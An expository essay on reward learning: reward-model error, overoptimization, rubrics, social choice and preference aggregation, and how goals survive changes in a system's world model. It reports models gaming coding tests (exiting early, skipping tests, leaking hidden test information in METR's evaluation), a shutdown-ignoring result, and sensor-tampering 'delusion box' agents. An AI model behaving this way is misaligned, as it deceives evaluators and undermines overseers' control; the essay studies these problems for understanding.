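*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the reward model's error into two parts. The error is how much the model's loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows exactly how often people prefer each reply.

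$$\text{error} = \text{embedding loss} + \text{agreement cost}$$

The embedding loss comes from distinctions that the embedding drops, and the agreement cost from preferences that the embedding preserves but no single score can reproduce.

Their example has three replies, where two-thirds of people prefer reply 1 to reply 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. This can happen even if each person is consistent, for example if equal groups rank the replies 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a share of two-thirds requires a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69. Going once around the cycle, the three differences should therefore add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But for any scores,

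$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + (r_3 - r_1) = 0$$

The best compromise is to give all three replies the same score, which predicts an even split in each comparison, with an average error of about 0.057. If the embedding distinguishes all three replies, all of this error is agreement cost.

Now suppose the embedding can't distinguish reply 1 from reply 3. Reply 2 beats one of them two-thirds of the time and the other one-third, so it wins half its comparisons with the merged pair. Equal scores fit these averages perfectly, and the agreement cost falls to zero. The embedding loss is now 0.057, so the total error hasn't changed.

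Dong and colleagues prove that, as an embedding becomes more detailed, a lower limit on the embedding loss falls while a lower limit on the agreement cost rises. In experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues, the total error was often lowest for embeddings of intermediate size. That result probably reflects imperfect fitting, because a perfectly fitted reward model could ignore the extra detail by giving the newly separated replies equal scores. A more detailed embedding therefore can't raise the lowest achievable error.

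Real votes contain cycles too, but their effect can be small. Xing examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from different language models. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the models' results against each other. If a single score per model explained every vote, chance would produce about 2.5%, and a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time. Still, the best single score per model lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote. The cycles may come from combining different people and prompts rather than from inattention, and the evidence for them is weaker if a tie counts as half a win for each model. A score that fits the pooled votes is not necessarily fair to the people who voted.

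### Different scores for equally good answers

Reward models can also give different scores to equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers. One popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3. It gave −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year.

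On prompts with several correct answers, four reward models scored a good answer above a bad one 93–99% of the time. But they gave two equally good answers similar scores (within a tenth of the spread of scores for that prompt) only 35–45% of the time. Benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can identify the better of two answers miss this problem.

Reinforcement learning responds to any difference in reward. In one experiment, 80% of the training comparisons favoured correct answers and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained on the reward learned from these comparisons got better at its task at first, then hedged more and more and got worse.

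Viswanathan and colleagues propose estimating how uncertain each score is, grouping replies whose scores are too close to separate, and giving each group a single whole-number reward. For one reward model, this raised the share of equally good answers with similar scores from 41% to 79%, but lowered the share of good answers that scored above bad ones from 97% to 83%. In 24 comparisons of training with and without grouping, grouping did better by more than one standard deviation in ten and never did significantly worse. All 24 used the same 8-billion-parameter language model.

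### Optimising a learned reward too far

A reward model is a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label comparisons, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised replies against a proxy and scored them with the 6-billion-parameter model, calling the result the gold score.

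The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original policy and the optimised one. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score R followed the formula

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α (alpha) sets the early gain and β now sets how quickly the proxy's errors overtake it. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of the second d. The divergence for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the results are:

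| Replies to choose from | Divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, then confirmed that it predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising divergence had the same effect as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings.

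Training without a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. Collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model slows the decline, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round brings a smaller gain.

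A low average error on the training data gives little protection, because optimisation can favour the rare replies that the reward model overrates, like the crash setting in the railway example. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For any fixed training distribution, a small enough error guarantees a nearly optimal policy, but for any fixed error above zero, some plausible training distributions still allow a very bad one. Penalties that keep the policy close to the original don't fully remove the problem.

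The latest measurements show how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Their theory treats the quality of replies as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, so a policy can't do better than pick the best of those. The best of 1,000 draws is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is only about 4.9 above it. The permitted divergence limits the gain in a similar way, because it restricts how selective the policy can be.

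To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%. The predicted curve explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold scores with noise-free labels and about 95–96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, so the exact form remains uncertain.

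The permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many would justify about 2.3 more units. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences, which may be less consistent than the gold model's.

### Automatic checks and written rubrics

For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model. It can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run tests on computer code, verify a formal proof or count the words in a reply. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Viswanathan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has been most reliable on such problems. The village could use such a check to confirm that a quota report adds up, but not that the survey behind it was honest.

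Rubrics extend the idea to tasks without a single correct answer. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points, and a language model usually judges which criteria a reply meets. For advice to a skipper, a rubric might give three points for stating the forecast wind speed, two for explaining what to do if the engine fails and one for being brief. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way on questions about medicine and science.

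Rubrics suit goals that people can divide into recognisable parts, and people can inspect each criterion. But an answer with an invented wind speed can earn all six points unless some criterion requires accuracy and the judge can verify it. As with any written reward, whoever writes the rubric can also omit something important or give it the wrong weight. Because the judge is a learned model, a policy can exploit its errors.

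Models do learn to pass checks without doing the task. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model in training had learned to pass coding tests by making the program exit before all the tests ran or by skipping tests.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found similar behaviour in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

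METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people if the model completes such tasks half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and that it normally counts cheating as failure. The result depended mostly on that choice:

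| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also says the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

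These numbers show that even in programming, where automatic checks work unusually well, people have to decide what counts as doing the task. A developer who trained a model on the same tests without detecting the cheating would have rewarded it. Because the numbers come from an evaluation, they don't show which training rewards caused the cheating.

### Keeping the machine uncertain about the reward

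One response to all these errors is to have the machine treat any reward it is given as evidence about what people want. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed one such method, called inverse reward design. In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. The designer wrote the reward without lava in mind, so it provides no evidence about whether lava is safe. A cautious robot that considers every reward the designer might have intended will go around the lava.

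An assistance game applies the same idea to an ongoing interaction. The person and the machine share a reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has a reason to observe, ask questions and accept correction. Suppose the machine is deciding whether to open a spawning ground to fishing. It estimates a 70% chance that opening it is worth 10 to the village and a 30% chance that it is worth −20.

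| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Leave the ground closed | 0 |
| Open it without asking | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Ask villagers who are always right | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Ask villagers who are wrong one time in five | 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 20 = 4.4 |

Asking the villagers is better than acting alone unless they are wrong more than about 46% of the time. The machine defers to them because its goal is to maximise an unknown reward, so it doesn't need a separate rule requiring obedience.

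This incentive weakens as the machine becomes more confident. If it is 99.9% sure that opening the ground is worth 10, acting immediately has an expected value of 9.97. Asking villagers who are wrong 5% of the time is worth only 9.49, so the machine doesn't ask. Not asking is reasonable if the confidence is justified, but a reward model trained on comparisons in which people missed an important flaw could be just as confident and wrong. In 2018, Ryan Carey showed that such a machine may ignore an instruction to shut down if its programmers made mistakes in its model of people or rewards.

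The researchers at Conjecture point out that further data could correct a learned reward after deployment, but they warn that continued learning can also make it drift away from what people want. The machine also has to interpret the corrections. If the villagers refuse to open the spawning ground, they may value the fish stock more than the machine thought, or they may have misunderstood the proposal. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, so the machine can't tell which is true from the villagers' behaviour alone.

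## Can one function stand for many people's interests?

The villagers may disagree about whether to open a spawning ground to fishing. A skipper might want to fish there this year, while a teacher wants the stock to last until her pupils are grown. A single reward for the whole village needs a rule for combining these preferences. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function. In the narrow sense, it turns everyone's rankings of the options into one ranking for the group, and in a broader sense, it turns everyone's utilities into one number. These rules belong to social choice theory, which Sen (1999) describes as a general approach to evaluating and choosing among alternative social possibilities.

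### A majority that runs in a circle

Suppose three villagers have to choose among a sea wall, a school and a fish market. The skipper ranks them wall, school, market. The teacher ranks them school, market, wall, and the fishmonger ranks them market, wall, school.

Two of the three villagers prefer the wall to the school, two prefer the school to the market, and two prefer the market to the wall. Each villager's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle. As in Dong and colleagues' example of three replies, no reward function can match the majority's preference on every pair.

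Voting on two options at a time hides the problem. If the village first votes between the wall and the school, the wall wins and then loses to the market. If it first votes between the school and the market, the school wins and then loses to the wall. So whoever sets the order of the votes decides what the village builds.

Circles don't always occur. For example, they can't occur when an odd number of villagers vote on quotas of 50, 100 and 150 tonnes and each villager likes a quota less the further it is from their favourite.

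### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not specific to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting all four of these conditions, which the encyclopedia entry *Sen, Amartya K. (1933–)* calls "seemingly uncontroversial":

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
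- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person's preferences always prevail.

The Borda count, a common voting rule, fails the third condition. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Suppose three of five villagers rank the options wall, school, market, and the other two rank them school, market, wall. The school gets 7 points and the wall gets 6. If those two villagers move the market to last place, the wall gets 8 points and the school still gets 7. The group's ranking of the wall and the school has reversed, although no villager changed which of the two they prefer.

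### What rankings leave out

The economist Amartya Sen traced the impossibility to how little information Arrow's framework uses. A ranking shows that the teacher prefers the school to the wall, but not by how much, or whether her gain is larger than the skipper's loss. Suppose we could measure everyone's utility on a common scale:

| | Wall | School | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper | 10 | 5 | 4 |
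| Teacher | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Fishmonger | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Sum | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| Lowest | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The same rankings that produced the circle no longer do. The sum ranks the wall first, and a rule based only on the worst-off villager ranks the market first. Both rules give a consistent ranking without a dictator.

The sum requires comparing people's gains and losses, while the worst-off rule requires comparing how well off they are. Sen showed how assumptions about which comparisons are possible affect whether a consistent, non-dictatorial rule exists, according to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on his award. Without such comparisons, knowing the strength of each person's preferences is not enough. If we double the teacher's utilities, she still makes the same choices, even between gambles, but the sums become 17, 19 and 20 and the market comes first.

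Arrow's theorem therefore rules out a single reward for many people only if that reward must meet his conditions using rankings alone. The designer has to supply comparisons between people, which no individual's choices reveal.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955, John Harsanyi gave an argument for one particular rule. Suppose each villager's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, and so do the village's. Suppose also that the village is indifferent between two options whenever every villager is. Harsanyi proved that the village's utility must then be a weighted sum of the villagers' utilities, apart from a constant:

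$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n$$

The shared indifference means that W can depend only on the villagers' utilities. A coin toss between two plans gives each villager the average of their utilities for the two plans, and the village's utility for the toss must be the average of its own two utilities. So when we average the villagers' utilities, W must average too, and only weighted sums do this.

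An agent that maximises a single expected return satisfies the four axioms. If it is also indifferent between two options whenever all the villagers are, it weighs their utilities against one another, whether or not its designer chose the weights.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling the teacher's utilities and halving her weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so equal weights mean little without a common scale. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in the village, but this observer must still compare different people's lives. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. If the skipper and the teacher disagree about how likely a storm is, there may be no shared set of expected utilities to add up.

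In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised another objection, based on fairness. Suppose a lifeboat has one place left and two people need it equally. An equally weighted sum of their utilities is the same whether the place goes to the first person, the second, or the winner of a coin toss, so it ranks all three policies as equally good. Many people think the toss is fairer, but preferring it violates the independence axiom. One reply is to count how the place was allocated as part of the outcome, which a utility function over histories can do. But the designer then has to specify what counts as fair, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help with that.

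### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

Even a village that agreed on the weights would need to know what people want and what resources they have. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argues that no central authority can have this knowledge, because it exists only in scattered and often contradictory pieces, and only individuals know how important their own ends are. He says that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind had all the relevant facts and a given system of preferences.

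Hayek's examples include a shipper who fills the empty holds of tramp steamers and an estate agent who knows about temporary openings. Their knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and loses its value quickly. Hayek claims that such knowledge can't enter statistics, because statisticians produce totals by lumping together things that differ in location or quality. Suppose a harbour office records 100 tonnes of fish and enough ice for 100 tonnes. The north quay may have 80 tonnes of fish and ice for 50, while the south quay has 20 tonnes of fish and ice for 50. The totals match, but 30 tonnes of fish will spoil unless someone who knows about the shortage moves the spare ice to the north quay.

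Hayek argues that totals are stable because people on the spot keep adjusting, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. A planner who relied on stable totals but took those decisions away from people on the spot would remove what keeps the totals steady.

Prices let people coordinate without collecting all this knowledge in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine closed or someone found a new use for tin. The price summarises the scarcity in a single number, and omitting the cause does little harm because most users should respond to either cause in the same way.

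Prices omit other things that matter. The price of cod may not reflect the value of the future stock unless someone charges for fish left in the sea. Prices also depend on what people can pay, so a rich buyer's wishes count for more than a poor one's. Hayek's argument shows that a market can use knowledge a planner lacks, but not that it weighs people's interests fairly.

### Lange's planners

Hayek and Lionel Robbins had argued that socialist planners would have to solve an unmanageable number of simultaneous equations. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered them in 1936 and 1937, before Hayek's essay on knowledge. Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* describes his proposal, in which the government would own major industries and a central planning board would set prices. Lange later explained that the board could start from arbitrary prices, then raise a price when demand exceeded supply and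 lower it when supply exceeded demand.

Suppose buyers want 120 − 10p tonnes of fish at a price of p coins, and boats supply 10p tonnes. The board knows neither formula. At a price of 4, it sees a shortage of 40 tonnes. If it keeps raising the price by 0.02 coins per tonne of shortage, the price goes to 4.8, then 5.28, and approaches 6, where supply equals demand.

Larger adjustments can fail because each one leaves the price further from 6. If the board changes the price by 0.12 coins per tonne, a price of 5 becomes 7.4, then 4.04, then 8.74. Lange acknowledged that he had assumed the process would settle down. He also thought computers had made his task much easier, since they could solve the equations directly. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) re-examines the debate in light of later computing.

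Faster computers help only with equations that someone can write down. According to Feiwel (1978), an allocation problem requires data on preferences, the terms on which alternatives are available, and a production function, which describes what the economy can make from its resources. Planners can work out the terms if they have the preference and production functions. Lange's method does this by trial and error, but someone still has to supply the preference function, which may reflect the wishes of planners, consumers or both.

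On Lange's view, a central objective can guide an economy whose details the centre doesn't know, as long as local managers respond to prices. Hayek's argument implies that using an objective written over central statistics will often lead to the same decision in situations that call for different ones. The two views are partly compatible, because Lange's board also relies on people who know local conditions. Lange and Hayek disagree about whether the board can learn enough from shortages and surpluses, particularly when the quality of goods varies or conditions change faster than the board adjusts its prices.

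### Averaging people who disagree

Developers who train one reward model on many people's judgements are combining preferences too. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects the judgements but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the identity of the person judging.

They imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Information about Pell Grants, which support low-income students in the United States, matters greatly to a minority of users and slightly annoys the rest. Suppose it is worth 20 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to the other 80%. Its average value is 3.2 per user, but 80% of users vote against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

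Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when every pair of options appears equally often, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula ranks options by their Borda count. A reward model fitted to the first set of votes from the five villagers would therefore rank the school above the wall, although three of the five prefer the wall. In the second set the wall wins, but the two villagers who favour the school could make the school win by falsely ranking the wall last instead of second.

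The fitted scores rank options by average utility if people's differences from the average are random in the same way for every option. Without that assumption, no method can always recover that ranking from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The Borda count also tends to give less weight to extreme preferences. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

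### How far below the best average

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility an alignment method can lose. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach and the average utility that the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half the average utility that was possible.

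They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula for their own utilities multiplied by β, which here measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. With β = 5, someone who values one option at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time, and the limit is about 2.5.

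Suppose 25 of 1,000 villagers would gain 1 from a lifeboat and nothing from repainting the harbour. The other 975 would gain nothing from the lifeboat but 0.01 from a repaint in any of 99 colours. When villagers compare the lifeboat with a repaint, the 25 almost always choose the lifeboat, while the 975 choose the repaint only 51.2% of the time because they hardly care. The lifeboat therefore wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and so does every colour. The pooled votes don't distinguish the lifeboat from the colours, although its average utility is about two and a half times as high.

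The standard method of fitting one reward and then maximising it does worse than this limit. When β is large, its distortion is at least about β, which is twice the limit. If the policy must also stay close to an earlier one, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. The fit is most accurate for the pairs that people compared most often, but the policy may have to choose between options that they rarely compared. For some ways of choosing which pairs people compare, the distortion can be arbitrarily large.

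These results assume that we can compare and average people's utilities, which Arrow's framework avoids. Gölz and colleagues treat high average utility as a minimal requirement, and a method that meets it can still be unfair to minorities.

### When everyone agrees and the reward disagrees

Other researchers test reward models against two criteria that need no comparisons between people. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the reward ranks them the same way. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of options, if such a ranking exists and the model can express it.

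Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that the usual fitting methods can fail both criteria when the reward is linear (a weighted sum of an option's features). A fishing example based on their construction has four plans and three villagers. Two villagers value an extra hour of fishing and an extra hour of harbour repairs equally. The third wants less fishing and doesn't care about repairs.

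| Plan | Fishing hours | Repair hours | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2,000 | +1,000 | 0.867 |
| B | +1,000 | +1,000 | 0.540 |
| C | No change | No change | 0 |
| D | −10 | +11 | −0.0009 |

All three villagers prefer D to C, because the first two gain an hour overall and the third gets ten fewer hours of fishing. But the reward that best fits their votes on all six pairs ranks C above D. It assigns 0.327 to 1,000 hours of fishing and only 0.213 to 1,000 hours of repairs, because those weights best match the two-to-one votes on the larger plans. Ranking C slightly above D worsens the fit very little. The first two villagers form a majority and rank the plans A, B, D, C, so the fitted reward fails both criteria.

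A more flexible reward would fix this example, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that both criteria can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. They also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the network's parameters have a suitable limit. Their voters can represent written principles instead of people. In that case, a reply could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward.

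These proofs show that failures are possible but don't show that they are common. The polynomial construction needs 8 options for degree two and 112 for degree ten, in carefully chosen positions. Ge and colleagues note that earlier work found no Pareto failures when the reward could take any value for each option, although majority failures remained. Large reward models may be closer to that case than to a linear reward, but they must also score replies that nobody has compared.

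Better data can help fitted linear rewards reflect many people's preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, these rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the differences between compared options are all the same size and spread evenly across all directions. Even then, the rewards can conflict with majority preferences.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) instead adds a separate correction to each option's reward and finds the smallest corrections that satisfy both criteria. If majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them. The corrections don't extend to new replies, so only the linear part is usable in practice. On one dataset of human judgements, a version that also penalises errors in the linear part had 16% fewer violations than the usual fit.

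### Other ways to combine interests

A designer could keep several reward functions, one for each group or objective. This preserves the disagreement, but an agent still needs a way to choose between the functions when it acts. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each reply. They tested this with data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Using a score near the bottom of each range reduced this to 13%, but accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Someone still has to decide how cautious to be, and a wide range doesn't show who disagrees or why.

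An explicit voting rule makes it clear how people's preferences are combined. Ge and colleagues propose one that fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the remaining option that wins the most majority contests. It skips an option if placing it there would violate a unanimous preference or if no linear reward could rank it there. The rule satisfies both criteria, but it assumes that a linear reward can express each voter's ranking.

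Nash learning from human feedback, another alternative, looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons. If every policy is allowed, it matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries. In the village's circle, it gives the wall, the school and the market a one-third chance each. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee when each person makes one comparison. However, it doesn't give the designer a score for each option, and it may have to choose between options at random.

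Bargaining starts from what each person would get if they failed to agree. John Nash's 1950 solution maximises the product of everyone's gains over that fallback. If every fallback is 0, the products of the utilities in the earlier table are 50 for the wall, 60 for the school and 120 for the market. Doubling the teacher's utilities doubles all three products, so the market still has the highest and nobody has to choose a common scale. But if the skipper's fallback is 3, the products become 35, 24 and 30, and the wall is chosen instead. Bargaining therefore favours people with better fallbacks. It can also violate the independence axiom when plans involve chance, so no single reward reproduces it in general.

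In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects, instead of maximising their combined preferences. For example, a system that assigns moorings could follow rules that the harbour's users had agreed on, such as giving damaged boats priority, without estimating how much each skipper values a berth. The system would sometimes miss an arrangement that everyone preferred, and the users would have to renegotiate when their rules didn't cover a case. They would also have to settle who takes part in the negotiation, including whether the teacher, who owns no boat, has a say.

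## What does a utility function refer to when the system's model of the world changes?

Even after a village has settled whose interests count, it must state its goal, such as "keep the cod stock healthy". A machine pursuing that goal has to connect those words to something, such as its sensor readings, its own model of the sea or the villagers' model, and each choice causes different problems.

### Scoring observations and scoring the world

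Suppose a camera on the quay photographs boxes of fish, and a reward function scores each photograph. The boxes may hold today's catch, last month's catch from the freezer, or ice under a thin layer of cod. If the photographs look the same, they get the same reward, no matter how wisely the villagers chose the scores. A utility function over histories of the world can assign different values to the three cases, because the boxes contain different things in each.

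The reward may still lead to good behaviour if fishing is the only way to fill the boxes. If the agent can also order ice, the same reward favours filling them with ice. The designer has to know which situations can produce each image and how easily the agent can create those situations. Scoring a sequence of photographs would expose some tricks, but different situations can also produce identical sequences.

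An agent that controls its own sensors can cheat even more easily. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out their argument. Suppose the highest possible reward is 1 per step, the agent averages 0.8 without the box, and it believes with probability p that the box exists. Trying the box is worth at least p. Ignoring it is worth at most 0.8p + (1 − p), so the box is the better choice once p exceeds about 83%, a level of confidence the agent can reach by exploring its surroundings.

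Hibbard proposes calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and what he values is their welfare, not the sight of them. For a history h and a learned model q, the utility is

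$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

where each z is a possible sequence of hidden states in the model. An agent that understood freezers could then give a low utility to boxes of old fish, even if they looked fresh.

In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three on/off variables. The agent observes two of them and earns 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its observations. The variables follow a fixed rule that fails at random 1% of the time. An agent that overwrites its observations misses those failures, so the accuracy of its guesses about the third variable falls towards chance. Hibbard proves that this agent does not overwrite its observations. The proof depends on the randomness, because in a perfectly predictable environment an agent that had learned the rule would lose nothing by overwriting them.

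Designers don't know in advance how the agent's model will represent the things they care about, as with the earlier paperclip-making machine. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, in text, pictures or numbers, and an algorithm that matches them to structures in the model. A description of "cod" might match no structure, or several. The match can also change, because the agent infers its model from its whole history. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the utility function must therefore depend on the whole history too.

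### A goal whose terms disappear

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies what happens when an agent adopts a better model that lacks the terms used to define its goal. In de Blanc's example, an agent has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer be defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects that a model contains.

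Defining utility over observations would avoid the crisis, since the agent's sensors stay the same, but it would bring back the problem of the fish boxes. De Blanc instead translates the goal by looking for a mapping φ (phi) from the new model's states to the old model's states. The agent can then value a new state by the old utility of whatever it maps to. The mapping may be probabilistic.

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a reverse mapping, φ⁻¹, and requires each model to simulate the other as closely as possible. For each action, let $T_0$ be the old model's rule for moving between states and $T_1$ the new one's. The mappings should satisfy

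$$T_1 \approx \phi^{-1}\, T_0\, \phi$$

The agent should be able to translate a state from its new model into its old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The reverse should also work, and both models should predict similar observations. This is a relaxed form of bisimulation. A search program adjusts the mappings between the models to reduce the mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

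De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right end. The agent can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the mapping his program found and, for comparison, the result of applying that mapping to a second goal.

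| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates as most people would expect. The second goal gives the new middle square half the utility. This is a reasonable compromise, but nothing in the old goal implies it.

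De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It handles only models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions never change. The search can settle on a poor mapping, so he reports the best of ten runs.

Another weakness is that the method compares models only by their predictions. Suppose both models include a deep reef that is either intact or ruined. The reef never changes and affects nothing the agent observes. A mapping that swaps "intact" and "ruined" leaves every prediction the same, so it fits as well as the correct mapping. The translated goal could then reward a ruined reef.

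### Locating a friend's happiness

People care about many things they never observe directly. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers instead of observing. A friend's happiness is a latent variable, because other people can only infer it from what she says and does. They still want her to be happy, not just look happy, and may want the same for strangers they will never meet.

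A utility function over physical states would therefore have to specify which states of the friend's atoms count as her being happy. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, the problem of finding what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to a latent variable in someone's model. De Blanc's agent has to translate between its own old and new models, whereas here a machine has to translate from a person's model to its own. Sometimes no translation exists. A villager may value the happiness of the ghosts of drowned sailors, but nothing in a machine's accurate model of the world would correspond to those ghosts.

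Asking people for their preferences doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines a machine that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a mass killing that few of the pictures show. People rank it low only when they notice the killing, so the machine may learn that they want killings kept out of the news. The machine could ask them to rank its actions instead, but people may be unable to predict the consequences or may even lack the concepts to describe the actions. People who lived before modern biology, for example, had no concept of genetic engineering.

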